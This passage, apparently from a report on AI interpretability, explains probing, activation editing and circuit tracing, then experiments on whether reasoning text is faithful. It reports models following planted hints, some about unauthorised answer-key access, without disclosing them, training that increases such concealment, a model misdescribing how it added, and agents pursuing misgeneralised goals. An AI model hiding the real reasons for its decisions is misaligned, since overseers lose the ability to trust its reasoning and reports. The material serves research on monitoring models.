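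$$g' = g + w_k$$

The researchers built 200 levels (25 designs, each in eight orientations) in which the agent could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent chose the short route. The researchers added the "never" direction along the short route and, at the start of the long route, the direction for moving down it. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level using the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random directions of similar size.

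| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe direction | Agent's path: random direction | Box's route: probe direction | Box's route: random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits worked surprisingly often. For the agent's path, their success rate also varied widely between random sets, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points. Disturbing the squares on the short path is probably sometimes enough to make the agent avoid it, whatever the edit represents. The box routes at layer 3 are the most convincing result because random edits there almost never worked.

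The researchers also used edits to help the agent. They took 200 blocked-corridor puzzles, none of which it could solve without waiting, and added the direction for stepping into the corridor, for pushing the near box out of the way, or both. The agent then solved puzzles it would otherwise have failed, which is hard to explain as mere disturbance. But the effect depended on the layer. Adding only the box's direction at the second layer did no better than a random edit.

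A probe may read a plan best at one layer even though the plan has the most influence at another. In a nine-layer version of the network, probes decoded box routes slightly better at layer 8 than at layer 6, but edits were far more effective at layer 6. Bush and colleagues suspect that several layers carry the plan while only layer 6 can change it.

### Reading the weights

Even when an edit succeeds, the network may not normally use exactly what the probe reads. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, came closer to settling this by inspecting a network of the same design, trained on 10-by-10 boards, without probes. In 59 of its 96 channels, they could see future paths directly. One channel, for instance, was active on the squares from which a box would later move right. They could not name a pattern in another 21. When they erased what the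 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37.

Taufeeque and colleagues also compared edits to these channels with edits along a probe's direction, across 10,000 moves. Editing the channels for the agent's movement changed its next move 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the probe. For box movements, the rates were closer, at 86.3% and 82.5%. They explain that some of the probes' weight was on channels that correlated with the plan without causing it.

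The highest success rate, 99.7%, came from editing channels that pass the chosen move on to the output. Such an edit controls the agent but doesn't show why it chose the original move, so a high success rate is not enough to make an intervention a good explanation.

The weights between the channels show how the network builds its plan. Some copy a "push right" activation one square further along, and others extend a route back from the target. Walls contribute negative values, which the same weights carry back along a route until the route's activation fades. Where two routes compete for a box, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one stays active. When the researchers deleted the weights through which the "down" and "right" channels suppress each other, both routes stayed active.

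This explains better than the plan alone could why the agent tends to take the shorter of two routes. Routes grow by only a few squares per tick, so the shorter one usually connects first and suppresses the other. The path channels do not encode length, although the small penalty for each step in training might suggest that the agent compares the routes' lengths. Taufeeque and colleagues used the head start of the route that connects first to make the agent take the longer one. They also strengthened the route-extending weights by 40%, and an agent that had trained only on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 one. New predictions of this kind belong near the top of Shi and colleagues' scale of claims about a network's computation.

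Much of this success depended on the choice of network and game. The network's memory lines up with the board, and the researchers could tell from the rules which concepts to look for and build any level they needed. Bush and colleagues report preliminary signs of planning in a more ordinary network and in a small version of Pac-Man. They also sketch how the method might apply to Breakout, where an investigator would probe for the bricks the agent is going to remove, then edit the activations to make it dig somewhere else. That would test more directly than moving the wall did whether the agent aims for tunnels.

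### Two goals that fit the same behaviour

Another advantage of Sokoban is that there is little doubt about the agent's aim. There was doubt in CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues something other than what the reward was for.

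"It ran right to get the coin" and "It ran right to reach the end" would have been equally plausible explanations of any training run, so footage of those runs could not have shown which goal the agent had learned. Changing where the coin appears during training can remove the ambiguity. Placing it at random in just 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for an agent to reach coins anywhere.

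Moving the coin still did not show whether the agent had learned to run right or to run to the wall, so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. The system also contained a critic, which estimates future reward and helps to train the policy but does not choose moves. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and seeing a coin made no discernible difference to them. Someone who used the critic to explain the agent's behaviour would have named the wrong goal.

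Looking inside the policy can help here, up to a point. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied another agent from the same project, which had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. In new mazes, it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the two paths split, three measures of distance predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The agent's goal thus depended partly on the maze, so assuming a single goal would be wrong for many runs.

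About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels were active at the cheese's position. The researchers replaced these channels' activations with ones from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place, so the channels also carry a little information about things other than the cheese's position.

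Setting just one of the 32,768 activations at that layer to a high value often drew the agent to the matching part of the maze, but this worked less well further from the usual path to the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues measured the average probability per step that the agent would take the direct path to a chosen square. It was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Moving the real cheese raised it further, which suggests that other parts of the network, which the researchers had not found, also track the cheese. An explanation based on the eleven channels would correctly identify a cause of the agent's behaviour but leave out others.

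### From game boards to robots

Researchers have begun to use these methods on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) steers such models by editing their activations, without retraining them, in simulation and on a physical robot arm. *Progress Probes P^2* (2026) uses linear probes to monitor a robot policy as it runs.

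The gap between decoding information and using it also appears in a robot model. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), probes decoded the model's grounding, the link between its instruction and the scene, with over 99% success. The researchers concluded that the fault lay later, in the part that produces actions. Probing helps narrow the search, but it doesn't completely rule out a fault in the earlier stages, because later stages may be unable to use information that a probe can read.

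Robot models also have no board for their activations to line up with. Their inputs mix pieces of image, words and readings of the robot's own position. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) describes a study of five models in which averaging activations across these parts of the input destroyed information needed for action. The weights of closed models may not be available, as *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations* (2025) acknowledges.

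### Chess concepts without a name

All the probes so far began with a concept that people could put into words. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many human chess concepts in the activations of AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, without any human games. But a program that plays better than any person may also use concepts that no person has thought of. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied another strong chess network and decoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in early layers but only 50 to 65% in deeper ones. The deeper layers may use different concepts, or they may encode the familiar ones in a form that is harder to decode.

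Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts unfamiliar to people. They used mathematical optimisation, rather than a probe trained on human labels, to search AlphaZero's activations for directions that might represent concepts, and selected ones that were both new and teachable. They then taught the concepts to four grandmasters and measured how much the players learned. The grandmasters did pick up the new concepts, so people can learn a concept even when nobody has a word for it.

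The test had only four players, and it measured whether people could learn a concept, not whether that concept had caused a particular move. Like Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary highlighting tool, a concept can improve people's decisions without faithfully explaining the model's. To explain one of AlphaZero's moves with a concept, an investigator would still have to change the activations along the concept's direction and see whether the program played a different move.

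## Tracing one addition through a language model

A language model covers so many subjects that nobody could list in advance the concepts worth probing for. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a method that builds such a list automatically and then traces how the concepts combine to produce a single token. One of their simplest examples is the sum 36 + 59.

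*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. The model completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95, mainly by using two groups of internal features in parallel. One group estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates another that stands for a sum near 92. The other group deals only with last digits. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the rough estimate of 92 is enough to select 95, which is 3 away, over 85, which is 7 away.

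When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its answer described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. They traced the 95 in this conversation too, and found the same features as before instead of that method. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add through adjustments that favoured right answers, whatever computation produced them. Its answer is a mild confabulation. Carrying the 1 is a correct way to get 95, and adding 6 and 9 overlaps with the last-digit path, but the description as a whole doesn't match what the researchers traced.

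### A dictionary of features

Because of superposition, researchers cannot read features off the individual entries in a list of activations. They first need to recover the directions, and one tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a second, much simpler network that must rebuild each list of activations by adding up just a few directions from a long dictionary.

Suppose a list has only two numbers, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The list (3, 4) can be written as 3 times (1, 0) plus 4 times (0, 1), or as 5 times (0.6, 0.8). Training penalises active features, so it favours the second version, which uses only one. Researchers then look at the texts that activate (0.6, 0.8) most strongly and try to name it. The arithmetic doesn't show that (3, 4) represents one concept rather than two in the original network.

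An autoencoder rebuilds one list of activations, but tracing a computation requires knowing how one list leads to the next. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore used a transcoder, which takes the input to a feed-forward block and predicts the block's output. In their cross-layer version, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the predicted outputs of that layer and all later ones:

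$$a^{l} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{l}\,x^{l}\right) \qquad\qquad \hat{y}^{l} = \sum_{l'=1}^{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{l' \to l}\,a^{l'}$$

Here $x^l$ is the list at layer $l$. The encoder weights $W_{\text{enc}}$ turn it into a score for every feature, and JumpReLU sets any score below a threshold to zero. The decoder weights $W_{\text{dec}}$ determine what each active feature adds to $\hat{y}^l$, the prediction of the block's true output $y^l$. Training minimises

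$$\sum_{l} \left\|\hat{y}^{l} - y^{l}\right\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{l,i} \tanh\left(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{l}\|\,a_i^{l}\right)$$

The first sum penalises bad predictions, the second penalises active features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Because tanh levels off, a very active feature is penalised only slightly more than a moderately active one.

The dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active on each token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, so the features failed to reproduce roughly a fifth of the feed-forward blocks' output. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a smaller dictionary, with 5 million features, for a nine-billion-parameter version of Google's open model Gemma 2 would take about 3,844 hours on an Nvidia H100, a high-end AI chip.

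Naming the features is also difficult. Addition is unusual because the researchers could test every feature on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly when it was active. They found several of their own mistakes this way. For example, they had concluded from ordinary text that the feature for "6 plus 9" meant "the sum ends in 5". They expect to do worse with behaviors like refusals, which involve dozens of similar features and more cases than anyone can test.

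### From a replacement model to a graph

Substituting the features for the feed-forward blocks gives a replacement model. It is easier to read than the original but not a very good copy of it. Ameisen and colleagues compared the two for an 18-layer research model, using tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The best replacement predicted the same next token as the original half the time.

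To study a single prompt, they modify the replacement model so that its output on that prompt exactly matches the original's. They first run the original model and record its attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on each earlier one. They then hold these patterns fixed in the replacement and, at each layer and position, add an error term, $y - \hat{y}$, for whatever the features failed to predict. Because the error terms correct every mistake in the features' predictions, the outputs would match however bad the features were. The match is therefore no evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

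With attention fixed, the researchers can draw the computation as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the likeliest output tokens. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection on this prompt. The edges into a feature add up to its score before the threshold. In a plain sum, unlike in the Shapley examples, each term contributes the same amount whatever the order. Error terms have no incoming edges, so an investigator who follows a path back to one can go no further.

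Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They rescale the edges into each node so that their absolute sizes add up to 1, put the results in a matrix $M$, and compute

$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

$M$ contains the direct influence of each node on each other node, $M^2$ the influence through one intermediate node, and so on. If half the input to "95" came from the feature for a sum near 92, and 40% of that feature's input came from another feature, this path would add 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the other feature's influence on the answer. Pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the total influence on the output. This typically removes nine nodes in ten, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges can remain. The researchers then group features with similar roles by hand, and the two neat paths for 36 + 59 come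 from a diagram of these groups.

### Testing the graph on the original model

Since the graph describes the patched replacement, Ameisen and colleagues had to test it on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They set groups of features to the negative of their usual values. Suppressing the feature for the final 6 shut down the last-digit path but left the size estimate mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. Suppressing the rough-size features weakened the estimate but did not affect the last-digit path. So the two paths seem to be separate.

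The specific wrong answers are harder to explain. The model might have reached 98 by adding the 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into these numbers.

Lindsey and colleagues found a better test in a list of references, where the "6 plus 9" feature was also active when the model was about to give the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", the model's prediction changed to 1998. The label they had worked out on simple sums correctly predicted the feature's effect in a very different text.

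Many of the other tests are easier to pass than they look. The technique fixes the outputs of the feed-forward blocks up to a chosen layer, so a feature's direct effect on the next feature is almost certain to agree with the graph. Only the later indirect effects and the final answer can realistically contradict the graph. The researchers usually chose the layer where the intervention had the largest effect. They often had to push features far below zero to change an answer, probably because the features they had found were only part of the mechanism.

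Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues also found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of switching the first feature off. When they disturbed the original model and the patched replacement in the same way, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers, which is worrying for long explanations because they depend on many steps in a row being right.

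### Where the method fails

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and even there they think they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. An experienced reader can often spot the key steps in a graph within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one or two hours, but the interventions take additional time. Anthropic puts the time at a few hours for prompts of only tens of words.

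Some failures come from the error terms. When the researchers traced the model's refusal of a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so they could not tell what triggered the refusal. In one of the better graphs, from the 18-layer model, features accounted for 80% of the input to the important nodes. The same graph got 61% on a stricter score that rewards complete explanations.

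Fixing the attention patterns also leaves part of the computation unexplained. In a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced this choice to a feature that marks the text after "(B)" as the correct answer, but it did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that information had come through attention. Anthropic researchers have since added attention to the graphs, though they describe the case studies as first attempts.

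A graph also normally includes only active features, but a decision can depend on a feature being inactive. If the manager asks why the refund agent didn't check the delivery date, the manager is asking about a computation that never happened. An investigator could compare the graph with one from a similar case in which the agent did check the date, but would have to know which comparison to make.

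A failure to find a feature is also hard to interpret. When Lindsey and colleagues studied how the model writes rhyming poems, they found features for the planned rhyme in about half of the poems. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the dictionary may have lacked a feature for the word. They caution that if a safety audit used the method and found no problem, that would be only modest evidence that the model was safe.

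### A transcript of 100,000 tokens

Each graph explains one token, and agents write thousands of them. Suppose a transcript has 100,000 tokens, of which the agent wrote 10,000 and the rest are instructions and tool results. At one to two hours per graph, reading the graphs for every token the agent wrote would take 10,000 to 20,000 hours, or five to ten years of full-time work. If the success rate stayed at a quarter, about 7,500 of those tokens would still have no satisfying explanation.

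In practice, an investigator would trace only a few important tokens, such as the one that begins the refusal, and other AI models could now do much of the reading. But each graph would be far larger than one for a short prompt. At 235 active features per token, a 20-token prompt has about 4,700 of them, and the full transcript has 23.5 million. Ameisen and colleagues can reduce the work by first computing only the most influential parts of a graph, but they developed and tested the method on short prompts.

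Choosing which token to trace is also difficult. A graph for the first word of the refusal email might lead straight back to the line "Order placed more than 30 days ago" in the reasoning text. The investigator would then need more graphs to explain that line, and perhaps others for the text before it, since mistakes often occur long before the end of a run.

Simpler attribution methods, which score only the input tokens, have related problems. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (2026) points out that existing methods need on the order of $M \times N$ operations to explain $M$ output tokens in a context of $N$ tokens. For a 50-token email at the end of this transcript, that is 5 million operations. The scores also become less faithful, because the reasoning text in between receives credit that belongs to the original input. The line about the 30 days could get a high score and the four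 earlier refunds almost none, even if the refunds had led the agent to write that line.

Outsiders can do this kind of tracing only on open models. Lindsey and colleagues describe a software library for it called Circuit Tracer, which supports small open models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Better dictionaries and more labour would reduce many of these problems. They may not help if several different explanations fit the network equally well.

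A circuit is a part of a network that carries out some behaviour. The tiny network in this example adds two binary digits, $a$ and $b$, and outputs the last digit of the sum. The output should be 1 only when exactly one input is 1, because 1 + 1 is 10 in binary. The network has four hidden units and outputs 1 whenever the total in the last column is above 0.5.

| $a$, $b$ | At least one | Both | Only $a$ | Only $b$ | At least one − both + only $a$ + only $b$ |
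|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If an investigator deletes the two "only" units, the totals become 0, 1, 1 and 0, and every answer is still right. This suggests that the network checks for "at least one but not both". Deleting the other two units instead leaves a circuit that gives the same totals but suggests that the network checks for "only $a$ or only $b$". Even a single circuit can be read in several ways. If the investigator treats a low value of the "both" unit as "on", that unit stands for "not both".

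Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed that this happens in trained networks. They trained small networks on logical functions of this kind and listed every candidate explanation, so they could be sure they had not missed the right one. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. When they instead started with candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network, several fitted.

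Something similar occurs in the 18-layer model. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues compared their cross-layer dictionary with an ordinary one that has a separate transcoder for each layer. The ordinary dictionary showed a chain of seven steps, all Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer one collapsed into features at the first layer. The cross-layer dictionary also hid a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. Its shorter graph is easier to read, but if the original model has that loop, the graph is wrong about it.

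Méloux and colleagues suggest that people may not need a unique explanation. An account may be enough if it predicts what the network will do and lets someone change that behavior. This standard seems reasonable for an engineer repairing the refund agent. It also fits the tiny network, where both circuits exist and neither is the whole explanation. It is less satisfactory when two accounts agree on every case tested so far but would differ on the next one.

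### Matching any algorithm to any network

An investigator who already has an algorithm in mind can test for it with an interchange intervention, which copies part of the activations from one run into another. Suppose the investigator believes the model's explanation that it carried the one. Adding 36 and 59 involves a carry, and adding 31 and 52 does not. If the model uses the schoolbook method and the investigator copies the activations that represent the carry from the second run into the first, the answer should change from 95 to 85, because the tens are now 3 + 5 + 0.

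To do this, the investigator needs a map that identifies which aspect of the activations represents the carry. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the map can be any function, any algorithm can be matched to any network under fairly mild assumptions. Roughly, the proof works because the activations usually contain enough information to identify the input. A powerful enough map could recover 36 and 59 from them and compute the carry itself. When the investigator changed the carry, the map could select new activations that make the network output 85. The test would succeed even if the network had never computed a carry.

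They also showed this with language models whose weights were random. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name, which an untrained model cannot do. The maps still matched the models to an algorithm for the task with 100% accuracy on interchange interventions, so the match came from the maps and not from the models.

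The usual reply is to allow only simple maps, such as Bush and colleagues' Sokoban probe. But allowing only linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues argue that without this assumption, researchers have no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be. Researchers can partly address this problem by checking whether the same procedure works just as well on a random network, as Adebayo and colleagues did with heat maps.

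The proof applies less directly to the traced addition because the transcoder computes each feature with a weighted sum and a threshold, and nobody fitted it to a particular method of adding. Lindsey and colleagues still had some freedom in how they grouped features and how strongly they intervened on them, but they removed some of it by fixing their labels and groups before measuring the effects of the interventions.

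### Going back to single neurons

Researchers built the dictionaries because they thought a network's own neurons were too muddled to interpret. In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that they had misread the evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the neuron for cat faces and car fronts in the image model InceptionV1 responds to a V shape common to both. Almost none of the neurons in that model's last layer had seemed interpretable. Cammarata attributes this to the model's architecture and weak tools. He reports that with the same size and training data, but later architectural improvements, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

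For language models, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. He calls the essay a working hypothesis, but other research supports parts of it. In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) had already shown that neurons describe a computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, and had traced circuits directly through them. In 2025, by contrast, Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders clearly outperformed neurons on their measures.

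Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, is active in texts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases it contributes the name "John". An automated description of when the neuron activates did not mention this name. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but most of these had some recognisable connection to the fact.

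If this holds up, it would remove some of the weakest parts of the addition study. Investigators wouldn't have to train a dictionary, and they could follow the network's own parts instead of a replacement that may compute the answer differently. There would also be no error terms if they kept all the neurons.

A graph that included every neuron would be enormous, so the difficulty of tracing depends on how many neurons matter at once. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through a few of its many feed-forward blocks. When they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen blocks, the model's prediction loss rose by 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same rise in loss. Larger models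 needed a smaller share of their neurons, down from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family. But the number of neurons per token, which is what someone tracing a decision has to deal with, was about twenty times higher in the largest Gemma 3 than in the smallest.

Some researchers are unconvinced. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that nobody outside the companies knows whether the techniques work on models with unpublished architectures, and that researchers wanted to look inside models partly to explain unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A neuron's label that is accurate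 on ordinary text can fail in those situations.

Some evidence suggests that readable neurons are useful in practice. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that these neurons help auditors discover hidden behaviours in modified models. The neurons also detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples.

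However, knowing what each neuron represents would not be enough to determine which circuit explains a behaviour. All four hidden units in the binary adder have a clear meaning, yet either of two different pairs can produce the answer. Labelling the feed-forward neurons also would not explain why attention brought the order date into the refund agent's decision and left the delivery date out.

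## Experiments in which models leave out the real reason

A model's reasoning text is far easier to read than its neurons, so investigators usually start there. To test whether the text leaves out causes of a decision, researchers plant a cause and check whether the text mentions it. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models this way by hiding a wrong answer in a block of metadata around a science question. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 chose the planted answer without mentioning the hint 38 percentage points more often than it chose the same answer when there was no hint. For two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3, the difference was 3 points.

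### How a hint experiment works

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. One says that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B, another that the model chose B in an earlier conversation, and a third that B came from unauthorised access to the answer key. The researcher asks each question with and without the hint and keeps the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer. A judge, usually another language model, then reads the reasoning text and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

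$$\text{disclosure rate} = \frac{\text{switches to the hinted answer in which the text acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

Some of these switches would have happened without the hint, because models sample tokens at random and small changes in wording can change the answer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that such effects switch 1 to 5% of answers, while hints switch 10 to 30%. Counting switches that the hint didn't cause makes the disclosure rate too low, because in those cases there is no influence to disclose.

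Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, correct for this by running each question many times. Let $p_1$ be the share of runs that give the hinted answer when the hint is present, and $p_0$ the share when it is absent. If the hint only ever makes that answer more likely, it must have caused at least this fraction of the hinted answers:

$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

If a reader finds the hint's influence in a share $D$ of the runs that gave the hinted answer, the corrected score is $D/R$, capped at 1.

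In their example, a model without the hint guesses among four options, so $p_0 = 0.25$. When given the hint, the model follows it 80% of the time and otherwise guesses, so $p_1 = 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.85$ and $R = 0.60/0.85$, or about 0.71. If the text revealed the hint in 60% of the runs with the hinted answer, the corrected score would be 0.85. But the hint actually caused 0.80/0.85 of those answers, about 94%, so the true disclosure rate would be 64%. The corrected score is too high because $R$ is the minimum share of those answers that the hint could have caused.

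### Disclosure rates in 2026

Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions and found 10,276 cases in which a model switched its answer after seeing a hint. Claude Sonnet 4, used as the judge, found that the reasoning text acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size predicted it only weakly. The rate also depended heavily on the type of hint and the judge. The other judge in this table is a keyword search, with a panel of three models for unclear cases.

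| Hint | Switches | Disclosed, according to Sonnet 4 | Disclosed, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose B earlier" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Automatic grader expects B | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two judges disagree most about the professor hint. The keyword search counts any reference to the professor's view, while Sonnet had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. A model can mention the professor and then present the answer as its own conclusion, so mentioning the hint is not the same as saying it was the reason for the answer.

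Users who see only the final answer learn even less about what influenced the model. A rougher keyword count found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Nobody had asked the models to list their influences in the answer, so leaving out the hint is not necessarily concealment. But a customer who has only the refusal email has much less information about the decision than a manager who has the transcript.

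Agents get much of their information from tools, and models disclose the influence of tool results less often than the influence of the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models contested questions along with evidence of the user's views. They put the same text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. Among answers that matched the user's views, they counted how often the reasoning text stated a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models did this less often when the text came from a tool, with gaps from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The rate also fell when models had to infer the user's views from raw material, such as emails, instead of reading a summary.

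Some of the matches may be coincidences, because each question had two sides and only 43 to 58% of answers matched the user's views, depending on how the models received those views. An answer that matched by chance would count as undisclosed. Such answers would be more common where a model used the evidence less, as OLMo did with tool results, so the largest gaps may overstate the difference in openness.

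Instructions did not reliably help. When Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source, the gap in silent matches between tool results and user messages narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For four of those seven, it narrowed mainly because silent matches became more common for user messages. The refund agent got the four earlier refunds from a database, so a manager can't assume its reasoning text will mention them just because they affected the decision.

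### The first experiments and the effect of training

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, they reordered the options in the prompt's worked examples so that the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and gave other reasons for their choice. The researchers read 426 explanations of biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

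Those models wrote out their reasoning only when a prompt asked for it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to reason before answering. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it disclosed this 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young later measured a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and suggests that the difference comes from more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and updates to the model. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, even for models with the same name.

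Chen and colleagues also trained a Claude model further by rewarding correct answers. The model disclosed its use of hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set. In another experiment, they rewarded the model for choosing the wrong answer that a hint pointed to. It learned to choose that answer almost every time, but in five of the six test environments it mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of cases. Training can therefore make a model rely much more on a hint without making it more likely to mention the hint.

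How often a model conceals a hint's influence can also change between training stages, as Dhoot and colleagues found in OLMo 3, whose developers published versions from each stage. After training on example answers, the model followed simple hints in 19% of runs and concealed this in 43% of those. It often described the conflict openly, as in "I'll go with B, but I'm not sure why". After the next stage, which trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, it followed hints in 15% of runs but concealed this in 57% of those, often by constructing an argument that ended at the hinted answer. A final stage of reinforcement learning reduced hint-following to 10% of runs, and the model still concealed it in about half of those.

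### When the working has to be written down

All of these hints were easy to use, so a model could copy a planted answer without mentioning it. Its reasoning text can then be a rationalisation added to an answer it already had. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that this changes when a task is too hard to do without written working, because the text is then part of the computation and a model that leaves it out will probably fail.

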